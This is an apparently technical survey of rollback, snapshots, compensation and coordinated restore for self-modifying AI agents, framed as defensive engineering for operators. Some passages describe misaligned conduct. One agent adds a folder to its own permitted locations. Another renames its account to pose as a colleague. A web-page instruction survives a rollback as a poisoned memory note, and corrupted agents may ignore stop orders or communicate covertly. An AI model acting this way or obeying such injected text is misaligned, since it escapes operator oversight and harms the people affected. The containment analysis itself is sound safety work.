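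Much of the gain comes from saving only what changed. On average, a step altered about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files. Part of the gain also comes from covering less of the machine. DeltaBox saves the task's files and the agent's processes, but not the operating system's kernel or files elsewhere. If an agent edited a startup script outside the task folder, a rollback would not undo that edit.

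For containment, the wider boundary is usually worth the slower rollback. A search needs dozens of rollbacks per task, but an operator who rolls back a faulty agent once a month can wait half a second. Fast saving is more useful than fast rollback, because an operator who can take a snapshot after every action loses little good work when rolling back. DeltaBox also keeps its snapshots inside the same virtual machine as the agent, which is fine for a search, but for containment they should be in the protected core.

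### Undo when a command fails

Yan's system borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. If S is the state of the files before a command and Δ the change the command makes, then

S′ = S + Δ if the command succeeds, and S if it fails

The system first sorts each command into one of three groups:

- Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run at once.
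- Commands on a list of destructive ones, such as erasing the whole disk, do not run.
- Anything else that changes the files, such as installing a package, runs after the system has copied the project folder. If the command reports an error, the system puts the copy back. Otherwise it deletes the copy.

Yan ran 20 attempts in each of four categories: reading, destructive commands, changes that failed and changes that succeeded. The system did the right thing in all 80. Installing a package in a project of about 250 megabytes took 6.51 seconds with the system and 4.69 without it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%.

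The perfect score is little evidence of how the system handles harmful actions, because the system decides whether to undo a command by checking if the command reported an error. A command that deletes the wrong folder without an error counts as a success, and the system then discards the only remaining copy. The list of destructive commands catches this only if someone foresaw that particular command. The design does clean up well after a half-finished installation, which is a common and annoying fault.

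Most harmful self-modifications would also be recorded as successes. For example, nothing failed when the Dispach agent added a folder to its own list of permitted locations. An operator who wants to undo such a change has to keep the copy after the command succeeds, for at least as long as someone may take to notice the problem.

### Why a self-modification is harder to undo

Restoring an old copy of everything also removes the good changes made since. An operator may want to undo one self-modification and keep the rest, but reversing the command is not enough to do this. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which an agent changes a timeout, the number of seconds it waits for a reply, from 30 to 60. Afterwards, neither the settings nor the command "set the timeout to 60" contains the earlier value.

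The undo therefore needs a record from before the change, showing that the timeout setting existed and that its value was 30. If the setting had not existed, the correct undo would be to delete it, since the harness may behave differently when a setting is absent.

A fixed undo command, "set the timeout to 30", would work here but fail on a copy of the agent where the timeout had been 45. Sah and colleagues accordingly test each undo from many different starting states. Their notation is:

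- s is the state of the harness before the change, and m(s) the state after it.
- w is a program that records facts about s before the change.
- r(s) is a receipt for anything the change created, such as a network connection. Nobody can record the connection's identifier beforehand, because it does not exist yet.
- u is the undo program, which works from the new state, the record and the receipt.
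- E(m, s) is the set of things the change actually affected, and C is the set it was declared to affect.
- L is the recovery language, meaning the operations that w and u may use.

A change is recoverable if

∃ (w, u) ∈ L : Pr[ u(m(s), w(s), r(s)) ≃ s and E(m, s) ⊆ C ] ≥ τ

where s comes from a chosen collection of starting states. In words, the language must allow a recording program and an undo program that together bring the harness back to an equivalent earlier state. They must do so from at least a share τ of the starting states, and the change must not affect anything undeclared. The symbol ≃ means "equivalent to", which ignores differences such as new time stamps.

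The check on E prevents a model from making its undo look complete by declaring fewer effects. The system works out the real effects itself, and in a separate test it detected all 300 effects that the researchers had deliberately left undeclared.

Sah and colleagues asked a model, gpt-oss-120b, to write one change for each of 600 tasks. To pass the recovery test, an undo had to work from all 10 of the starting states used for feedback and from at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden groups. Of the 600 changes, 478 improved the agent's capability. Of those 478, 281 passed the recovery test and 197 (41%) failed it.

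The failures were very unevenly distributed:

| What the change affected | Changes that worked | Of these, not recoverable as written |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Middleware | 76 | 75 |
| Event listeners | 100 | 9 |
| Files and network connections | 61 | 35 |
| Several of these at once | 60 | 31 |

The timeout example comes from the only group without failures. Middleware is the set of small programs that each request passes through in a fixed order, such as one that limits how many requests the agent may send. Undoing a change to middleware means restoring both the programs and their order. An event listener is code that runs when a certain event occurs.

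In ordinary repair, the model was told that its undo had failed and could try again up to four times. With the basic recovery language, this recovered none of the 197 changes, whichever of four kinds of feedback the model received. To find out why, Sah and colleagues built an oracle, a fixed program without a language model. It records the old state of everything the change touches and undoes the steps in reverse order. The oracle recovered 48 of the 197 changes with the basic language and 191 with an extended one, which can also restore middleware, listeners, files and network connections.

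The failures had two causes. In 143 cases, the basic language lacked the necessary operations, so retrying would not have helped. In the 48 cases where the basic language was sufficient, the model lacked information, and it repaired 38 of the 48 once the feedback listed the exact places that still differed. With the extended language and only general feedback, it repaired 180 of all 197. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, repaired only 18 of 48 changes that needed the extended language, while the first model had repaired 47 of them.

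These results come from a modelled harness with about 1.2 kilobytes of total state and no outside services or unmanaged programs. A change to a real harness can leave traces in more places, so the share of unrecoverable changes could be quite different.

Even in the model, a simpler method did better than EvoUndo: taking a snapshot of only the parts that a change affected. On 300 new tasks, the researchers made one change, then a second, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot always failed, because it removed the second change too. When the second change was elsewhere, the smaller snapshot succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When both changes affected the same part, such as the same middleware list, the smaller snapshot succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded on a task where the smaller snapshot failed.

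Sah and colleagues acknowledge this and say that EvoUndo is meant for state that a system cannot simply copy back, but they have not shown that it works better there. For most self-modifications, then, the protected core should save the affected parts before the guardian lets a change through. This needs no language model and very little storage. It does not solve the harder problem of undoing a change that later changes build on, where both methods failed about half the time.

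### What the agent should remember

A complete rollback also erases the agent's memory of what went wrong, so the agent may well make the same mistake again. AgentRewind therefore restores the conversation and the files but adds a note about the failed attempt. The agent decides when to go back and how far, and it writes the note.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalogue a folder without changing the six deliberately damaged files in it. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there tried to damage the files again but could not reproduce the originals. Another version started from scratch after each failure and lost its finished repairs every time. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept the repairs, read in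 its note that the setting was destructive, and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. Without the note, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% of an agent that never restored an earlier state. This was probably because the agent repeated its errors, and a run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. When the system restored the files but left the failed attempt in the conversation, the rate was 65.9%, so a short note was evidently more useful than the full record of the failure.

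The tasks suited the method because a checker reported to the agent after each attempt which requirement it had missed. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, are more careful about what the note may contain. Suppose an agent takes a key from a drawer, gets stuck and goes back to before it opened the drawer. It is still useful to know that the key was in the drawer, but "I have the key" is now false, and an agent that believes it will fail in a new way. Their system keeps four kinds of information outside the snapshots: the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which has to come from the restored state. If an observation depended on an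 action that has since been undone, the system treats it only as history, and the agent should check it again.

The agent also has less control than in AgentRewind. It can ask for a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it and a selector picks the latest point at which the obstacle is gone. The reviewer and selector are calls to the same model as the agent, so they lack the independence a guardian should have.

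On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the full system with DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% of the tasks. It completed 70.5% when it kept lessons but never rolled back, and 69.4% when it rolled back but withheld the lessons from the agent. A plain agent with neither completed 67.9%. Rollback and lessons work better together, though the gains are much smaller than in AgentRewind's tests.

### When the memory carries the fault

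In both systems, the model that made the mistake also explains it, and its explanation can be wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that a lesson drawn too broadly rules out options that would have worked. For example, after one failed installation, an agent might note that a package is broken when only the version was wrong, and avoid the package from then on.

The problem is worse if the failed attempt involved someone else's instructions. Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to raise its memory limit before installing an update. It does so, the servers crash, and the operator rolls the agent back. The agent might write in its note that the limit was still too low and should be higher next time. The web page is gone from the conversation, but its instruction has survived as a lesson in the agent's own words. Sah and colleagues cite *Zombie Agents* (2026), in which an attacker's text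 entered an agent's long-term memory and led to unauthorised actions in later sessions. Tallam's experiment with an unrestored memory suggests a similar risk.

Sorting the memory into categories does not solve this problem. It helps remove claims that the rollback has made out of date, but a false claim about the environment can still pass as a fact. Neither system's main tests included an attacker, so they show that notes help an honest agent, but not how often a note would bring back a corrupted agent's fault.

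How much an agent should remember after a rollback depends on the reason for the rollback. After an ordinary mistake, the agent should keep its note, because there is good evidence that such notes help. If the operator suspects that something has corrupted the agent, the restored agent should start without any text from the failed run, as in safe mode. The operator can write it a short note instead, and the safest contents are facts that someone has checked, such as "this program overwrites its input files in its default mode".

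The operator also has to go back to a snapshot made before the fault was introduced. Restoring the latest snapshot that doesn't show the problem preserves the most work, but a poisoned note may sit in memory for weeks before it affects anything, and every snapshot from that time contains it. If a test reliably detects the fault and the fault never disappears once introduced, the operator can repeatedly test the middle snapshot and rule out half of those remaining. Finding the last clean snapshot among 1,000 then takes about ten tests.

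A busy operator cannot write every note. But a note that survives a rollback is a self-modification, so the guardian could check it, for example by replaying the task with and without the note. Exo's guardian, as designed, would let the note through unchecked.

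## What a restore cannot undo

If an agent pays an invoice and the operator then rolls the agent back by an hour, the agent loses its record of the payment but the supplier keeps the money. Restoring a system does not recall the outputs it has already sent, which is known in distributed computing as the output commit problem. The classic solution is to hold each output until the system has saved the state that produced it, so that recovery never has to go back past that point. This works for crashes because a crashed system only needs to return to its latest saved state. An operator who rolls back a corrupted agent has to go back further, past outputs it sent long ago.

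A payment is an external effect, meaning a change outside the recovery boundary. Even a snapshot of the agent's whole machine does not include a bank's records.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

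Besides external effects, a restore can leave the cause of the failure in place. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In another 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A language model classified the runs. Most of the tasks were research questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that handle orders or payments.

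### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

| Kind of action | Example | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent edits a file that the snapshot covers | Restoring the snapshot |
| Compensable | The agent books a hotel room with free cancellation | A new action, the cancellation |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a customer list to a stranger | Nothing recalls the email; the operator can only limit the damage |

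*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in this way before the agent runs, with an extra class for partly compensable ones. An action that nobody can compensate for then needs explicit authorisation. A tool's name is not enough to classify an action. A flight may or may not be refundable, a hotel booking becomes irreversible when the cancellation deadline passes, and deleting a database is reversible only if a backup survives.

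Several correct actions can also add up to a bad result. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent cancels the trip. The hotel refunds the €700, but the flight is non-refundable. Checking both prices before booking would have prevented the loss.

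### Compensation

Compensation is a new action that offsets an external effect. The idea comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addresses slow database transactions. A database usually locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so one that takes hours can delay others that need the same data.

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a series of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that each take effect immediately. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction C for each step that may need one. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

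T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the lower sequence, the saga stops after step j and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. If a customer wants five seats and the booking fails after three, the system cancels the third seat, then the second, then the first.

A compensation undoes the saga's own change without restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the saga adds one, and other customers then add five, which makes 46. The compensation subtracts one, leaving 45, whereas writing back the old value of 40 would also erase the other customers' reservations.

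Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) note in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that the result of compensating for a transaction may still differ from what would have happened without it. For example, someone who saw a full flight and booked elsewhere does not return when a seat becomes free.

### How a compensation fails

A database can undo an ordinary transaction using only its log, but a saga also needs the program that performs the compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore discuss how to store that program so that it survives a crash. A self-modifying agent could also break a compensation program, such as the one that issues refunds, by editing its own code, so these programs belong in the protected core.

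The compensation may also crash halfway, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each step safe to repeat. "Cancel booking 812" is safe to repeat, but running "refund €50" twice pays out €100. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, suggests retrying a failed compensation and calling an operator if it keeps failing. It also warns against taking an irreversible step too early, so in the trip example the agent should book the refundable hotel before the non-refundable flight.

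Sometimes the agent does not know whether there is anything to compensate for. If it charges a customer's card and gets no answer, the charge may or may not have gone through. Refunding a charge that never happened gives money away. The charge can also go through after the refund, so the customer may pay for a cancelled order.

Even a successful compensation does not undo what other people have done in the meantime. If a supplier has started production because of an agent's offer, withdrawing the offer does not recover the supplier's costs. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed controls such reactions. The only general protection is to keep others from seeing an action until it is final.

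### A restored state that never existed

A restore can also combine parts of the agent's state from different times, as when files and running programs fall out of step. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, give the example of an agent that has to remove malicious code from a project before its release:

1. The system saves a snapshot of the infected files before the agent edits them.
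2. The agent removes the malicious code. A trusted scanner checks the cleaned files, and the agent records that they passed.
3. A later step fails, and the user restores the files from the snapshot.
4. The malicious code returns, but the agent still has the record of a clean scan, because the snapshot did not cover it. The agent may now release the infected files as verified.

The scan result is genuine and the snapshot is intact, so checking either for tampering finds nothing. If the scan result included a fingerprint of the files it covered, comparing it with the fingerprint of the restored files would reveal the mismatch.

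Wu and colleagues list five conditions under which a technically correct restore can lead to a harmful result:

- **Incomplete internal state.** The snapshot omits something the agent relies on, as in the scan example.
- **Inconsistent snapshot.** The snapshot covers the necessary parts but takes them from different moments. The conversation may come from after a successful test and the files from before the repair that the test checked.
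- **Stale external state.** The outside world has changed since the snapshot. An agent with an old list of recipients may send confidential documents to someone who has left the company.
- **Different choices on replay.** The restored agent repeats a step and gets a different result. If a test checks a random sample of cases, the sample may contain a defect the first time and miss it the second.
- **Unrecorded external effects.** The rollback erases the agent's record of something it did. An agent that has just created a password for a cloud service may create another, while the original stays valid and nobody keeps track of it.

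Repeated rollbacks make replay more dangerous. If a random test catches a defect 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs misses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Keeping every test result outside the recovery boundary prevents a later pass from hiding an earlier failure.

### How common the five conditions are

Wu and colleagues tested five systems on the same 347 benchmark tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs. Terminal-Bench supplied 241 of the tasks and AgentBench, which covers operating-system commands, databases and a simulated household, supplied 106. After each run, they restored one randomly chosen snapshot and used AI agents to check which of the five conditions occurred. They also inspected the results by hand and found the automatic labels 99.5% accurate.

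The table shows the share of each system's 347 runs in which a condition occurred, calculated from the published counts.

| System | Main contents of snapshot | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Stale | Different on replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Harness's records | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | Harness's records | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | Working files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3.2% |
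| Cline | Working files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1.2% |
| E2B | Whole machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

Saving the whole machine eliminated both internal problems but not the external ones. Hermes and Cline often produced inconsistent states because they can restore files and conversation to different points. Cline also lets the user restore both to the same point, which should avoid the mismatch.

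Wu and colleagues counted a condition if the affected information could change the outcome of the task, so these percentages include ordinary failures and are not rates of security breaches. They turned 30 of the findings into attacks, and all 30 succeeded, so at least some of the hazards are exploitable. They also warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because the systems save snapshots at different times.

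The low figures for unrecorded effects are misleading, since few of the tasks involved outside services. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the saving of its record. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted before saving the record, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it saved the record first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened.

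These figures show that changing the order only swaps one error for another, but an operator can still choose the less harmful one. Sending a reminder twice is usually better than not sending it, whereas a missed payment is often easier to correct than a duplicate. Because the interruptions were deliberate, the figures do not measure how often such failures occur in practice.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

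Banks and other services often detect duplicate requests by a unique reference attached to each one. If the same reference arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without repeating the action. This assumes that a retry is identical to the original request.

A language model writes its request again after a restore, and the new version may differ from the first. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The system restores the agent to a snapshot from before the transfer, and the agent sends the transfer again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a separate payment, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. Settings meant to make a model's output predictable do not fully prevent such differences, because small rounding errors in the hardware can change the text.

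In a test with a simulated bank, duplicate payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test used one model and a simple scenario, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Part of this problem is easy to avoid if the protected core, rather than the model, creates the reference. The core could do this when someone approves the payment and keep the reference outside the recovery boundary, so that a retry carries the same one. But if the restored agent splits the payment in two or uses a different payment service, the reference may no longer match anything.

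A rollback can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The agent deletes the data, and someone then restores the agent to a point just after it received the approval. The agent holds the approval again and has no memory of using it. If the service checks only whether the approval is genuine, the agent could use it to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded against a service that made only this check, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

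A restore can also bring back permissions that the operator has withdrawn if the snapshot includes the agent's list of permissions. The current list should therefore stay in the protected core when the agent goes back to an older version.

### Effect logs

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 27 (6%) offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact and systems that compensate for a half-finished task. Even fewer can undo a completed external effect. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses or what resources it requires.

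One remedy is an effect log, a record of external actions that stays outside the recovery boundary. Before each action, the protected core writes an entry such as "about to pay invoice 118", and it adds the result afterwards. A rollback leaves the record of the payment in place.

ACRFence would use such a log to catch reworded requests. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the logged ones:

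- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent receives the recorded answer and the action does not run again.
- If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If it reuses a spent permission, the system warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues had not implemented this defence when they published the paper, so its accuracy is unknown. The comparing model could mistake a legitimate second payment for a duplicate, or an attacker could word a request to mislead it.

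An effect log also has a gap. If the system crashes after sending a payment but before recording the result, the log shows only that the agent intended to pay. Trofimov and Novikov set out what can then go wrong:

| What the system does | What may go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sends the payment again | The supplier receives it twice |
| Assumes the payment succeeded | The supplier receives nothing |
| Requests a refund | The refund is for a payment that never happened |
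| Abandons the task | The payment stands although the order does not |

Waiting avoids all four errors but leaves the task unfinished. A reliable solution needs support from the service, such as a way to check whether the payment went through or a reference that prevents a repeated request from paying twice.

Services have no complete standard way to tell an agent that they offer such help. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol's standard labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but have no field for checking an action's outcome or naming the tool that compensates for it. About 26% of the tools had no labels, or 47% when one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools was excluded. A tool may still offer these functions, but operators have to check each tool separately.

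### Delayed release

Another remedy is to hold back an agent's external actions until its task passes a check. The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) releases the actions only if the task fits the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. If the task fails the check, the system discards the waiting actions and rolls back the local changes. Once it has released the actions, it can only audit them or compensate for them.

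Delayed release is the cleanest of these remedies because it prevents the effect, but it does not suit every task. An agent negotiating a price has to send an offer before it can learn the reply. Services can make delay more practical by offering quotes or temporary reservations, as in the trip example.

Releasing several actions together is also difficult. If the system crashes after buying a non-refundable flight but before paying for a non-refundable hotel, the user is left with only the flight. Avoiding this requires both companies to prepare their purchases and then confirm them together, which few independent services do.

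The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the fault. Holding payments for an hour helps if a monitor raises an alarm within minutes, but not if a poisoned note influences the agent for weeks and every payment passes the check.

### Single-use permissions

A narrow permission can block a repeated action even if the agent rewords it. For example, an agent might receive permission to pay one supplier €500 once, instead of general access to an account. The bank records that the agent has used the permission and rejects another attempt, even if the payment reference is different.

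The record of used permissions must not roll back with the agent. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, in which a single-use permission reappeared after someone restored Vault's database. Restoring the agent and its permission store together would likewise make used permissions available again.

A single-use permission also does not show whether the action succeeded. If the bank marks the permission as used and then crashes before paying, the agent cannot try again without a new approval. That is safer than a double payment, but someone has to find out what happened. Many services have no such permissions and accept any request from a logged-in account, so the protected core has to enforce the limit itself.

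### Reconciliation before resuming

Before a restored agent resumes work, the operator can compare its state with the outside world, a step called reconciliation. An ordinary program can go through the effect log, query each service to find out which actions were completed, and give the agent an up-to-date list. It should also repeat any check whose subject has changed, which in the malware example means scanning the restored files again.

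Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, such as "now" and "current state". After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. Saving the actual date or file version instead removes the ambiguity.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for self-evolving agents that records each intended action and later matches it with a receipt. The system does not guarantee that every action happens exactly once, and it does not automatically compensate for earlier actions. A compensation, such as a refund, counts as a new action that needs its own permission. This is sensible, because an agent that can issue refunds without approval could do as much damage with them as it did with its original actions.

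Reconciliation finds only effects that appear in the log or in a service's records. If the agent used a shell to contact a website directly, what it sent may not appear in either. The effect log therefore depends on complete mediation. The outside world can also change between the check and the agent's next action, so the system should repeat the most important checks immediately before that action.

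Compensating for an action becomes harder once other agents have acted on its result. If one agent orders parts and another arranges their delivery, cancelling the order does not cancel the delivery, so the operator may have to stop and repair both agents.

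## Stopping and restoring every agent at once

Once a fault has spread from one agent to others, repairing the first agent leaves the others working from the information it sent them. A restore-all returns the whole group to an earlier saved state. *Error Recovery in Multicomputers Using Global Checkpoints* (Tamir and Séquin, 1984) proposed an early version for machines built from many small computers. The machine would save its entire state at intervals and return to the last saved state whenever it detected an error. Tamir and Séquin designed this for programs that do not interact with anyone while they run. Agents send messages and make payments while they run, and their faults can go unnoticed for weeks, so the last saved state is often the wrong one to restore.

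### The procedure

1. **Stop the agents.** The systems that host the agents freeze their processes without ending them, because working memory may hold evidence. A message asking the agents to stop is not enough, since a corrupted agent may ignore it. The order has to come from the same outside authority that can stop a hung program. Jobs that an agent started elsewhere, such as a scheduled task on a rented server, need a separate stop.
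2. **Revoke credentials.** The operator cancels the agents' passwords and access keys at the services that accept them. Some keys keep working until they expire, so it helps to issue keys that last only minutes.
3. **Block messages.** The mediator closes every link between agents and holds whatever is waiting for delivery.
4. **Preserve evidence.** The protected core copies the frozen processes, the files and the message log to storage that no agent can reach, because the restore will overwrite much of what shows how the fault began.
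5. **Choose a clean point.** The operator looks for a snapshot of each agent from before the fault and checks that the chosen snapshots fit together.
6. **Restore.** The agents return to those snapshots, along with any shared service they changed. If one of them retrained a shared model, the old model has to come back too. The agents receive new credentials and their current permissions, not the ones in the snapshot.
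7. **Reconcile.** The operator compares the effect log with the records of outside services and decides which effects need compensation.
8. **Restart in stages.** A few agents resume with narrow permissions, and the others follow if nothing goes wrong.

The first three steps should start together. If a script freezes 1,200 agents one at a time, taking two seconds for each, the last agent keeps working for 40 minutes. Closing the mediator's links takes one command and stops the spread through official channels while the script is still freezing agents.

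The group that restarts first has to be large enough to reveal a fault that survived the restore. Suppose an agent with the fault shows it on 5% of days. A single agent will probably show no fault for a week, but 60 agents running for one day have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of showing it at least once. This assumes that the agents behave independently and receive the usual mix of work. A fault that only appears when a particular customer writes in could stay hidden much longer.

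### Snapshots that fit together

The chosen snapshots have to form a consistent cut, a set in which no agent has received a message that its sender has not yet sent. Let tᵢ be the time of agent i's snapshot, and suppose agent i sends a message m at time s(m), which agent j receives at time r(m). The set is consistent if, for every message,

r(m) ≤ tⱼ ⟹ s(m) ≤ tᵢ

If the recipient's snapshot includes the message, the sender's snapshot must include sending it. Otherwise, after a restore, the recipient acts on an order that the sender has no record of giving. The sender may then give the order again or decide against it.

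The opposite case, a message that was sent but has not arrived, does not break the rule, because the message was just in transit. But Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a system that promises reliable delivery must save such messages and deliver them after the restore. Otherwise, the sender may wait indefinitely for a reply to a lost message.

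When each agent takes snapshots on its own schedule, a consistent cut may lie much further back than anyone expects. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, all start at 9:55 with a saved initial state. They take these snapshots:

| Agent | Snapshots |
|---|---|
| A | 9:55, 10:00, 10:20 |
| B | 9:55, 10:05, 10:25 |
| C | 9:55, 10:10, 10:30 |

They also send four messages, which arrive immediately: A to B at 10:02, C to A at 10:03, B to C at 10:08, and A to B at 10:22. At 10:35, the operator finds a fault in A and has to return it to its 10:20 snapshot. The consequences run as follows:

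1. A is back at 10:20 and has not sent its 10:22 message. B has received that message, and B's 10:25 snapshot includes it, so B must return to 10:05.
2. At 10:05, B has not sent its 10:08 message. C's snapshots from 10:10 and 10:30 both include it, so C must return to 9:55.
3. At 9:55, C has not sent its 10:03 message to A. A's 10:20 snapshot includes it, so A must go back further, to 10:00.
4. At 10:00, A has not sent its 10:02 message to B. B's 10:05 snapshot includes it, so B must return to 9:55.

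The process ends with A back at 10:00 and B and C back at the start. A has lost 35 minutes of work, and B and C have lost 40 minutes each. Undoing the fault required going back only 15 minutes, which is all each agent would have lost if the three had saved a joint snapshot at 10:20.

This cascade is called the domino effect, a term Brian Randell introduced in 1975. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) defines it as one error leaving several interacting processes with no ability to recover, which can happen if they do not coordinate. In the example, a single message at 10:22 set off the cascade. Without it, A could have returned to 10:20 alone, and B and C would have kept all their work.

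### Taking a joint snapshot

Saving every agent at exactly the same moment is difficult, because computers' clocks differ and messages take time to travel. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this with a special message called a marker, which has no effect on the work itself. Applied to agents, the method goes like this:

1. One agent saves its state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing links before it sends anything else.
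2. An agent that receives its first marker saves its own state at once, then sends markers on all its outgoing links in the same way.
3. Each agent also saves the messages that reach it on a link after it has saved its state and before that link's marker arrives. These messages were in transit.
4. The joint snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming link.

The method requires links that deliver every message in order. Any message an agent sends after saving its state then arrives after the marker, when the recipient has already saved its own state, so the message can't appear in the snapshot.

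Chandy and Lamport illustrate the danger with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records one process while it holds the token, then records the link between the processes after the token has been sent, the record shows two tokens. If the token were a manager's single-use approval, restoring from that record would give the agents two approvals.

The saved set may describe a combination of states that never existed at any one moment. Chandy and Lamport prove that the group could still have reached this combination from its state when the recording began, and could have gone on from it to the state in which the recording ended. The saved set is good enough for a restart, but an investigator who wants to know what happened at a particular time also needs the logs.

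A mediator can take a joint snapshot more simply by holding all deliveries, telling each agent's protected core to save, waiting until every core has confirmed, and then releasing the messages. The old snapshot stays valid until the last confirmation arrives, so a crash halfway through still leaves a usable one. Elnozahy and colleagues prefer methods that avoid such a pause because it can slow the work considerably. Agents already spend seconds waiting for the model's replies, so a short pause probably slows them less than it would a scientific calculation. One slow agent can still hold up the rest, so the mediator needs a time limit after which it abandons the attempt and keeps the old snapshot.

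The protected core should save the agents' states whichever method the operator chooses. Markers work only if every participant follows the rules, and a corrupted agent might save a false state or send its marker late. The agents must also have no unofficial links to each other. If two of them exchange notes through a shared package store, as OpenAI's agents did, the notes travel without markers, and the saved states may be inconsistent even if they look consistent.

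### Limiting the rollback further

Two other techniques could have reduced the losses in the example further. The mediator could trigger a snapshot of an agent's state just before delivering each message to it. B would then have had a snapshot from just before 10:22, and since it sent nothing afterwards, the cascade would have stopped there. A would have lost 15 minutes, B 13 and C nothing. Saving this often used to take a lot of computing resources, but with systems such as DeltaBox it now takes little.

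The other technique is to log everything unpredictable that happens to an agent and replay it. B returns to its 10:05 snapshot, and the system feeds it the recorded messages and results up to just before 10:22. During the replay, B sends the same 10:08 message again, so C does not have to go back. Elnozahy and colleagues note that this method is generally immune to the domino effect, provided the log captures every event whose outcome could vary. A language model's replies can vary, so the system has to supply the recorded replies instead of calling the model again. It also must not repeat payments or other external effects.

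Both techniques limit the rollback to agents that the message log connects to the fault, which works well for ordinary crashes. If the operator suspects that agents have been communicating in secret, the log can no longer be relied on to show which agents are affected. Restoring the whole group to one joint snapshot loses more work but depends less on the log.

### Choosing a clean point

A consistent cut can still contain the fault. The joint snapshot at 10:20 helps only if A's fault began after 10:20. If A had picked up a poisoned instruction at 10:01, it could have passed the instruction to B at 10:02, and B could have passed it to C at 10:08. All three agents would then be suspect in the joint snapshot, even though every message in it has a sender and a recipient.

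An operator can look for a set that is both clean and consistent in this order:

1. Estimate when and where the fault began.
2. Follow the message log forward from that point and mark every agent that received something from an affected agent, directly or through others.
3. For each agent, take the latest snapshot from before it could have been affected.
4. Check the set for messages that an agent has received but the sender has not sent, and move the recipient back to an earlier snapshot. Repeat until no such message remains.

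The search always ends, because there are finitely many snapshots and each step goes to an earlier one. If A has a fault at 10:01, the search selects A's snapshot from 10:00 and B's and C's from 9:55, the same ones that the domino effect led to. The independent snapshots are more useful in that case, because they go back to before the fault.

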